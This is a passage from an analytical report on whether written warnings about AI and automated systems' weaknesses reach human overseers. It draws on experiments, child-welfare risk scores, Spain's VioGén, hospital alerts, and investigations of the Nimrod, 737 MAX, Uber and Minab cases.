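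Real systems resemble this last condition, but with a much weaker pattern. A caseworker using the invented housing system will see many correct recommendations for people with variable pay and some wrong ones for everyone else. Few caseworkers would discover the pattern on their own. This is the best argument for giving them the document, but Bansal and colleagues did not test whether telling players the pattern would have solved the problem. Their results also exclude the worst-performing quarter of players, so unselected people might learn more slowly.

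In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people the option of using generative AI to make diagrams. The researchers set the AI's error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%, with the errors on either easier or harder diagrams. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment did not test whether people could learn which diagrams the AI would get wrong.

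### General warnings and overall accuracy

A general disclaimer that an AI can make mistakes is easier to write than a description of where it makes them, but it contains no information about which outputs to doubt. At best, it makes people more careful with all of them. The general warnings that Skitka gave students in simulated flights had at best a partial effect. That was only one laboratory task, but the result fits what signal detection theory predicts for a warning that doesn't make people better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

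An overall accuracy figure is somewhat more useful, because the overseer can learn p from it. At 95% accuracy, the best threshold with the costs above is 1.9. But in the invented example, the overseer would apply that threshold to all 1,000 outputs, even though it is far too high for the subgroup and too low for the rest.

People also revise a stated figure based on what they see. Cabrera and colleagues cite a study by Yin and colleagues that found people agreed with an AI slightly less when its observed accuracy was lower. An overseer who sees mostly easy cases could therefore come to think a system is better than its model card indicates, and become less vigilant before a difficult case arrives.

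### When the document goes out of date

Developers often update AI systems, and an update can make a system better on average but worse for the person overseeing it. Bansal and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which a more accurate version of an AI reduced the joint performance of the human and the AI because it made new errors where people had learned to trust it. A model card written for the old version could also lead overseers to trust the new version where it makes new errors.

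Some weaknesses persist after a model is updated. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and grouped the failures that users did not visibly react to into eight types. When they replaced the original answers, from about 2024, with answers from three newer models, failures became much less common, but the mix of types seemed stable. These types are much broader than a weakness affecting one subgroup, such as dialysis patients, so the finding does not mean that a particular entry in a model card will stay true.

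A weakness can become less serious even if it stays in the same subgroup. If the error rate in the invented subgroup fell from 30% to 5%, the best threshold would rise from 0.23 to 1.9, and checking every case there would no longer be worth the false alarms. The overseer therefore needs a current error rate as well as a description of the weakness. Users' complaints are a poor way to estimate that rate, since users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures that Potts and Sudhof found.

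### Testing a real risk document

None of these experiments gave people a document that a provider had written for a deployed system. The descriptions in the bird and hotel-review experiments were about a simulated AI, and an algorithm wrote the lessons in the traffic-light and exam-question experiments.

Mozannar and colleagues came closest to testing this. Before starting, their participants read a "human-AI card" based on the model card. For the traffic-light task, it listed the AI's training data, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image. The AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish this kind of breakdown. But everyone read the card, including the people who received no lessons, so the experiment measured the effect of adding lessons, not the effect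 of the card. The researchers suspect that the card helped the comparison group. If so, the lessons would have looked more effective in a comparison with people who had read nothing.

A direct test would need a group without the document. In the sepsis example, researchers could give some nurses the company's real model card, others the hospital's one-line warning about dialysis patients, and others neither. They would then plant sepsis cases that the model had missed, some in dialysis patients and some in other patients. By comparing how many cases each group caught, they could see whether the warning helped with dialysis patients and whether it made nurses less careful with everyone else.

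## What do overseers do in real workplaces?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed wrong risk scores to the staff of a child-abuse hotline. Researchers could ethically plant such errors only in a simulation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the county's records to check whether staff had followed the wrong scores. They often had not, which is a better result than most laboratory experiments would suggest.

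### A software fault at a child-abuse hotline

The hotline's screeners decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from county records of the family's past contact with welfare, criminal justice and health services. The model estimated how likely each child was to enter care and how likely someone was to report the child again, and the screen showed the highest score. If any child scored 18 or more for entering care, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case.

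Because of the fault, some database queries returned zero when the real value was higher. The displayed score was usually still right or nearly right, but sometimes it was far off. The researchers could later recalculate the score screeners should have seen and compare it with the one they did see, so they knew when the output was wrong, which is very rare in workplace data. They had 11,802 reports that came with a score and left the screener a choice.

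Screeners investigated 66% of flagged cases, so they overrode the flag about a third of the time. When the flag appeared only because of the fault, they investigated 57%. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers' visits supported these decisions, as the county then provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with too low a score, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

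The screeners knew what the caller had said, which the model did not use, and they could look up the correct values in the county's records. They had also made such decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that all this helped, but they could not test it. The county discovered the fault only later, so no document could have warned the screeners about it, and they corrected the errors by looking at the case.

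The result has limits. Screeners still investigated most of the wrongly flagged cases, at a rate only nine percentage points lower than for flagged cases in general. Social workers visit only the families that screeners refer to them, so the visits can't show whether children were safe when a screener closed a flagged case. The fault also didn't affect cases at random. A false zero matters only for a family that has something on record, so cases scored too low may have looked more serious anyway.

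Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalysed the data with a regression on 23,626 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The main finding held, but they also found slight automation bias around the flag. Other things being equal, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower when a flag should have appeared and did not. The screeners' decisions produced much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the model alone would have.

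This protection may weaken as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a follow-up study of the hotline, found that less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than colleagues who had done the job without it. Screeners who have never worked without the score may have less practice reading the records behind it, though following it closely is not in itself a mistake.

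### Caseworkers who explained the score away

Child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, largely disregarded a similar score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score, and they saw it after discussing the case and forming a view. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score, which was high in both cases, and no significant association between scores and decisions. The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, and both the tool and the meetings have changed since.

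These transcripts come closest to showing overseers using a documented limitation. In a compulsory three-hour course, the county had taught caseworkers that the score was based on historical data, not the current report. Caseworkers gave this as a reason when they disagreed with a score. One said that a child's physical injury would justify an investigation whatever the score, and that without the family's long history the score "would be a 1".

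However, caseworkers cited this limitation selectively. The researchers never saw one question a score that agreed with the team's view, although the same limitation applied to those scores. Caseworkers also cited limitations that did not exist. Some attributed scores to a parent's criminal record, which this model did not use. A few admitted they had not read the training materials. The researchers did not check whether the teams' decisions were better than the scores, so the teams may have been right to disregard them. But the study shows that overseers can cite a genuine limitation to defend a decision they have already made.

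*Better Together?* (2025) reports a larger field experiment that measured outcomes. Hundreds of child-protection workers had access to a score that they were free to consult or ignore, and they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Access to the score helped them protect children from the most severe harm, the worst 1% of the distribution. Because the experiment compared having the score with not having it, the result supports giving staff both a score and the freedom to depart from it, but it does not show that the individual departures were correct.

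### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish police, by contrast, almost always accept the risk level assigned by their software, VioGén. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007, and it covers women who report violence by a current or former male partner. An officer fills in a form, and VioGén adds up the weighted answers to assign a risk level, which determines how much police protection the woman gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to the ministry's data and took this figure from a 2014 publication. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials were still giving a figure of about 95% a decade later.

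The newspaper also looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The system had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk. That is a serious failure, but about 87% of all active cases were at those two levels in 2021, according to Eticas. The women who were killed therefore tended to have higher ratings than others in the system, although the comparison is rough because the killings took place over many years. The figures also do not show how often officers had evidence that should have led them to raise the risk level.

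Overriding the software can also make things worse. In one case, VioGén rated a woman at low risk and officers, without further enquiries, lowered this to "not appreciated", the level for no apparent risk (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). In September 2020 a national court, the Audiencia Nacional, held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect her adequately.

By the time of Eticas' audit, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. The current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), keeps this rule and lets officers raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover. It also abolished the "not appreciated" level, partly because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. The ministry thus dealt with a known weakness by changing the scale instead of relying on each officer to remember that "no risk"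 could be wrong.

Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the ministry is preparing a new protocol with additional risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders. The sixth step from a finding to an intervention requires this feedback, although here it came after many deaths.

### Alerts that hospital staff dismiss

Hospital staff, by contrast, have a reputation for dismissing most of their software's advice. The best-studied examples are prescription warnings, most of which come from fixed rules rather than a learned model. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites an older study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people see so many unimportant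 warnings that they stop paying attention to any warnings. At one medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing alerts and so miss the ones that matter. But clinicians are right to dismiss some alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that went off whenever depression appeared on a patient's list of past problems, even if the patient was in hospital for something else. The nurse also couldn't act on the alert from the alert itself.

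More recent data show that the override rate depends heavily on the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024. The alerts warned prescribers when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of the alerts overall, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

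The patient's history made an even larger difference. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% of the alerts for other patients. A doctor might reasonably continue a drug that a patient has tolerated for years, or might just be renewing a prescription out of habit, and the override is the same in both cases. The study's figures do not show which patients came to harm.

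Erlangen University Hospital in Germany tried to prevent excessive alerts by evaluating its medication software and adjusting the settings before introducing it. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) then examined whether the alerts that staff saw were appropriate and relevant to the patient. An override rate is hard to interpret without this kind of assessment.

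### Time, authority and blame

Overseers often have little time to look for errors. The teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three minutes on the family's history, and they spent only one minute on some reports. Their cases were often ambiguous, so even a team that suspected a score was wrong might not have had time to check.

Spanish police have a growing caseload. Eticas counted 69,391 active VioGén cases in January 2022, and *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) puts the number at around 110,000, although the categories changed in between. Officers must reassess a woman at extreme risk within 72 hours and one at high risk within a week. Eticas cites observations that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, but it had no data on how this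 affected the women.

Raising a risk level also uses police resources. According to Eticas, VioGén's developers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the protection that police could provide. An officer who raises the level in many cases could soon exceed that capacity. The 2025 protocol requires officers who cannot provide the required protection to tell their superiors and record this in the system, which at least makes the shortage visible to someone who can assign more staff.

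The rules for overriding strongly affect how often people do it. In Allegheny County, staff need a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case but not to investigate one. In Spain, officers can't lower a score. Both rules make it harder to reduce protection than to increase it, which makes sense if missing a child or woman in danger is the worse mistake. Override counts therefore partly reflect how easy the rules make it to override.

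The same is true in hospitals. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's software stopped 97% of questionable prescriptions at its "mandatory" alert level, 54% at the "warning" level and 1% at the "reminder" level. The comparison exaggerates the effect of authority because pharmacists recommend the strictest level for the most dangerous errors, which doctors would probably take more seriously anyway. Still, the reminders added to the number of alerts while stopping almost no questionable prescriptions.

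Requiring people to justify an override can make them think harder, but it can also make agreement the easier choice. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score". In Spain, Eticas found it unclear whether the officer or the system is responsible for the final risk level. An officer who leaves a low score unchanged can point to the software if the woman is attacked, but changing the score is the officer's own decision. None of these studies measured how much fear of blame affects overrides. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, creating an illusion of control.

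### What an override rate leaves out

Police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén's scores may reflect automation bias, or the scores may have been right most of the time. Spain has no recalculated scores like Allegheny's to show which ones were wrong. Whether the woman is later attacked is an imperfect guide, because police protection may prevent the attack that the score predicted.

Some of the agreement may also be forced, because an officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it, and the records then show acceptance. Other disagreements may never appear as overrides. The 2025 protocol allows officers to complete the initial form as often as necessary before they send the file to the court, within a 72-hour limit, and only the last version counts. This is meant to let them add information as they find it, but an officer who disagrees with the result could also reconsider a borderline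 answer and get a different level.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, as the painkiller alerts show. Allegheny's records are more informative because they identify which flags were wrong. Screeners overrode 43% of the wrong flags, compared with 34% of all flags, which shows some ability to tell wrong flags from correct ones.

### Records that would connect an override to a document

None of these studies traced an override to a finding in a risk document. Allegheny's screeners corrected a fault that nobody had yet documented, and the Spanish and hospital data do not show what staff had read. In Douglas County, the caseworkers' arguments matched what they had learned about the limitation in training, but no study compared them with caseworkers who had not been told about it.

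To find such a link, an organisation would have to keep several records together. In the invented housing benefit system, which makes more errors for applicants with variable pay, the city would need to record:

- which version of the risk document was in force, and when each caseworker read it or took training on it;
- whether the applicant had variable pay, marked automatically so that the record does not depend on the caseworker noticing;
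- the caseworker's view before seeing the recommendation, the recommendation itself and the final decision;
- the reason for any override, with variable pay as one of the options;
- the result of a later check on a sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations.

The city could then compare staff who had received the warning with staff who had not, as in the proposed test with nurses, but using real cases. The stated reasons alone would not be enough, because a caseworker might choose "variable pay" to defend a decision made on other grounds, as the Douglas County teams seem to have done with their score's limitations.

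Parts of this already exist. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied the reasons clinicians recorded for overriding an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients. Spain's 2025 protocol requires police to keep the dates of training courses that cover data protection, attendees' names and evidence that they passed. The ministry could keep the same records for training on VioGén's known weaknesses and link them to officers' decisions to raise a score.

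## Where did the link break in investigated accidents?

Accident investigators can often reconstruct what an organisation knew before it put a system into use, what it told the operators, and what they did when the system failed. Ordinary workplace records leave this out. Official reports on a British military aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX and an Uber test car give much of this information. Two American military cases from 2026 are far less certain because only press accounts of them are public. Neither the British aircraft nor the 737 MAX used AI in the modern sense, but both crews had to cope with what a risk document had missed or wrongly assumed.

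### An unfinished safety case

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out on Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, soon after it refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he put much of the blame on the aircraft's safety case. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn it up, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

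The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE still left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was the danger of fire around a hot-air duct, which Haddon-Cave considered the most likely source of ignition. When BAE handed over the work, it gave the ministry's team the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ signed it off without reading BAE's reports.

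Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption among those involved in the Nimrod safety case that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but the safety case was meant to find hazards that had not yet caused an accident.

The chain from finding to intervention broke at its first step, because the hazard was listed but nobody had properly assessed it. Nobody could therefore have told the crew how serious the danger was. A warning would not have helped them much once the fire had started, as they had no means of putting it out. The people who could have prevented the accident were engineers and managers working on the safety case years earlier. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have led them to find and deal with the fire risk.

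The review found similar faults in many of the ministry's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's complaints about excessive length, obscure language and a failure to concentrate on major hazards. The ministry also routinely outsourced the work to consultants, some of whom might never have seen the aircraft type they were writing about. These faults would also cause trouble later in the chain, since a maintenance engineer is unlikely to find the one dangerous duct in a very long document, even if its authors assessed the duct correctly.

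### A hazard assessment that relied on pilots

Boeing identified the hazard that later brought down two of its 737 MAX aircraft, but misjudged how pilots would respond. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a wrong reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

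This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, respectively. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, compared what the pilots did on these flights with what Boeing had assumed they would do.

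Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". "Major" meant that the failure was unlikely and could reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. The category mattered because it determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training would be. To arrive at it, Boeing assumed that pilots would:

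- readily recognise that the system was moving the controls without their command;
- counteract it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength;
- act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column;
- follow a memorised procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", in which they switch off the motor that moves the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, and adjust it by hand.

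Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed them.

Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator. The test reproduced the stabilizer's movement, so the pilots felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop, but it left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of an imminent stall, and alerts reported that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The test therefore showed whether pilots could handle a moving stabilizer, but not whether they would pick it out among several alarms that all seemed to need attention.

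Boeing left MCAS out of the pilot manual and training. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a plan within the company to downplay the function and a rejected proposal for an indicator light. It also reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Someone at Boeing therefore had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond promptly well before any airline flew the aircraft.

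Flight data show that real crews responded very differently to the same fault. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew noticed that the aircraft was pushing its own nose down and used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer motor. When they turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off again and flew to their destination adjusting the stabilizer by hand. The next crew used the ordinary switches on the control column to counter MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not counter it fully the last few times.

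After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The revised manual described the possible effects of a wrong sensor reading and included instructions for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the trim motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

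The crew may have forgotten the instruction, or may have seen no other way to regain control. The NTSB said that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Either way, this crew had a written procedure that the Lion Air crews lacked, and it was not enough to prevent the crash. Before the first crash, the link broke at Boeing, in how it recorded the risk and communicated with pilots. By the second, pilots had better information, but acting on it in time was harder than the procedure made it seem.

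The NTSB's criticism applies to other manufacturers as well as Boeing. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB was still worried that manufacturers did not have to use validated methods for this. An impact assessment that lists "a caseworker will review every rejection" as a safeguard has the same weakness, unless someone has tested under realistic conditions whether caseworkers notice wrong rejections.

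### A test driver who was not watching

Uber also relied on an attentive person as a safeguard. On 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night with a bicycle. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

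The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene when the system failed. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking and a function to detect whether the driver was alert, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that Volvo's braking system had not been compatible with its own and admitted that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

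Uber had told its operators to watch the road and forbidden them to use phones. This operator had been on the road for about 19 minutes and was watching a video on a phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit that ran the tests also had no formal safety plan or separate safety division.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The company also supervised its operators poorly and did too little to prevent complacency. It had camera footage from inside the cars but rarely reviewed it, and the NTSB thought removing the second operator had made this lack of supervision worse. In Skitka's experiments with students, pairs caught no more errors than individuals, which is a reason not to treat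 a second person as a guarantee. But those pairs were not supervising each other's phone use, and a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the video.

In this case, the operator knew the most important fact, that the car needed watching. A more detailed account of the software's weaknesses might have made the operator more careful, but someone who isn't looking at the road can't see that a person crossing it is a case the software handles badly. Uber could have predicted the inattention, since its operators had to watch a car that drove itself acceptably most of the time. After the crash, Uber changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

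An earlier crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed, is a better example of a documented limit that later contributed to harm. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, died when a truck turned across the road. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was for limited-access roads, which have no ordinary junctions, but the software also worked on other roads, including this one. Federal investigators found that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver had relied too much on the automation. They also criticised a design that let people use Autopilot in ways the manual warned against. In March 2019, another driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida.

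### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images, social media posts and verified videos, and found signs of a precision strike at about the time of attacks on the local naval base. By late September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. The United Nations regards the strike as a war crime and points to outdated target data, according to heise online's *UN* (2026).

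The evidence about the strike itself is therefore strong, but the information about its causes comes mostly from unnamed officials, whose accounts have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who agreed and said that the outdated information had given the people reviewing the target little reason to doubt it. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described a series of preventable failures to Bloomberg. According to Torpey's summary, these included too much reliance on an AI product from the software company Palantir.

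According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, also describes a missed note and systems that did not communicate.

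If these accounts are right, someone had written the finding down, but it never reached the people choosing targets. This is much like a model card that stays in a hospital's purchasing department, except that the missing information here was about a particular building rather than the AI's general accuracy.

A second possible break concerns the AI itself. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and manage targets. According to the same Chinese summary, some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

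Even if Palantir's reply is correct, the staff's expectation could have contributed to the deaths. If Maven didn't check the age of its data, the staff needed to know this, because otherwise they could take the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. That would be an error of omission, which Skitka's advance explanations did not reduce. But no published document shows what Palantir or the military had told the staff about this limit, so it is unknown whether they were told about it and ignored it.

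Another of Maven's limits had been public since 2024. Military Times cites figures showing that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. A reviewer who knew these figures might have checked Maven's image identifications more carefully, but the figures would not have helped them tell whether a building's record was seven years out of date.

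Speed probably made checking harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first-day figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but this is not the time reviewers had for each target, since they may have prepared many targets long before and several teams could have worked in parallel. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them might have been unable to keep up.

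As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings. According to Egypt Independent, independent investigators had sent theirs to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Crust News, a site openly hostile to the administration, cited a Bloomberg report that the findings would be withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

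The military has nevertheless acted on some of the lessons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, reports that Palantir has upgraded the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

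The other military case is a near miss. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the Iran war. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but an analyst who had used AI had misidentified the cargo.

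The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. According to Keating, the sources called the report "entirely false" and said military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. One believed the incident had almost started a war.

Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias, but the public evidence does not establish this. Keating also notes that CNN's account does not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. The AI may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread a correct output or given the AI a poor source. These mistakes would require different warnings, and only the first would clearly involve trusting a wrong output.

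Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some officers had always failed to question their sources or to brief colleagues on uncertainty. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from. If so, the commanders who received the report and were deciding whether to board the ship would have needed a warning as much as the analyst did. They could not judge the risk of an AI error unless the report explained how the analyst had used AI. It is unclear from CNN's account, as Keating relays it, whether the report included that explanation.

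### What incident databases record

Collections of incident reports should be the easiest place to find cases in which a written limit later caused harm. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The reports contain a free-text description and codes for the type of problem. The form has a field for whether the operator was a health professional or a patient, but no dedicated field for which warnings the operator had read. A manufacturer may write that the user did not follow the instructions, though it has an interest in saying so. The FDA cautions that reports can be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and that researchers cannot use them alone to calculate how often a problem occurs.

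Suppose the hospital in the sepsis example filed a report about a dialysis patient whose infection the alert had missed. The report would probably describe the patient's condition and say that no alert had fired. A researcher could learn from the model card that the company had documented this weakness. But unless the hospital chose to mention its one-line warning, the researcher could not tell whether the nurse had never seen the warning, had forgotten it, or had remembered it but been unable to act.

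Databases of AI incidents often contain even less about operators, because many of their entries come from news stories. For example, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that includes the entry *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). The entry contains an AI-generated summary of how Chinese companies used AI to analyse satellite images and publish American troop movements, and an explanation of why this counts as an incident or hazard. The AI did what its users wanted, so the entry is useful for studying the misuse of AI, but it involves no failed overseer and no documented weakness.

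Nobody seems to have published a count of how often incident reports record what the operator had been told. Even among the five cases above, only the investigations of the 737 MAX and the Uber crash cover this in any detail. In the Nimrod case, nobody had properly made the finding, so the crew could not have been told about it. The public does not know what the military staff in the other two cases had learned about their AI tools.

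### Successful interventions and hindsight

Accident reports also give a distorted picture of how often oversight fails, because a successful intervention rarely leads to an investigation. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight recovered from the same fault that killed the next crew, but investigators reconstructed that recovery in detail only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight. If an engineer had replaced the sensor correctly that night, the recovery would probably have remained a routine maintenance entry.

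After landing, that crew's captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for control pressure. The NTSB's account of the conversation does not mention the repeated nose-down movements or the switches that had stopped them. If the captain did leave them out, the next crew did not receive the most useful information the first crew had learned. Feeding the result back is the sixth step in the chain, and a successful intervention can make that step seem less urgent.

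Investigators mostly study cases that ended badly, so they cannot tell from those alone whether a broken link made the accident more likely. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 organisations have an unread warning in their files, and that every organisation has a 1% chance of an accident, whether or not anyone has read the warning. Of the ten accidents we would expect, about eight would involve an unread warning. Each report could reasonably describe the warning as a missed opportunity, although reading it would have made no difference. To measure the effect of reading warnings, researchers would also need to know how many organisations had unread warnings and no accident.

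The 737 MAX case is less vulnerable to this objection because investigators could compare several crews facing nearly the same fault and trace how a wrong sensor reading moved the aircraft. But three flights are too few to show how much pilots' chances would have improved if they had been told about MCAS earlier, and the crew that recovered had not read about it either.

Hindsight also distorts judgement, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone who looks at the 2018 satellite images of Minab today knows that the building was a school, so the coloured walls and football pitch seem like obvious signs. An analyst at the time would have seen them among many other images, without knowing which site would matter eight years later. Similarly, the fire risk on the Nimrod was one of many hazards that BAE had left open or unclassified. An investigator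 could reduce this bias by mixing the warning that preceded the accident with a sample of other warnings from the same files, then asking experts who don't know the outcome which ones they would have acted on.

However, some failures can be recognized without hindsight. QinetiQ had a duty to check BAE's work but signed off the reports without reading them, which would have been a mistake even if XV230 had never caught fire.

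## How can a documented hazard be turned into a trigger for action?

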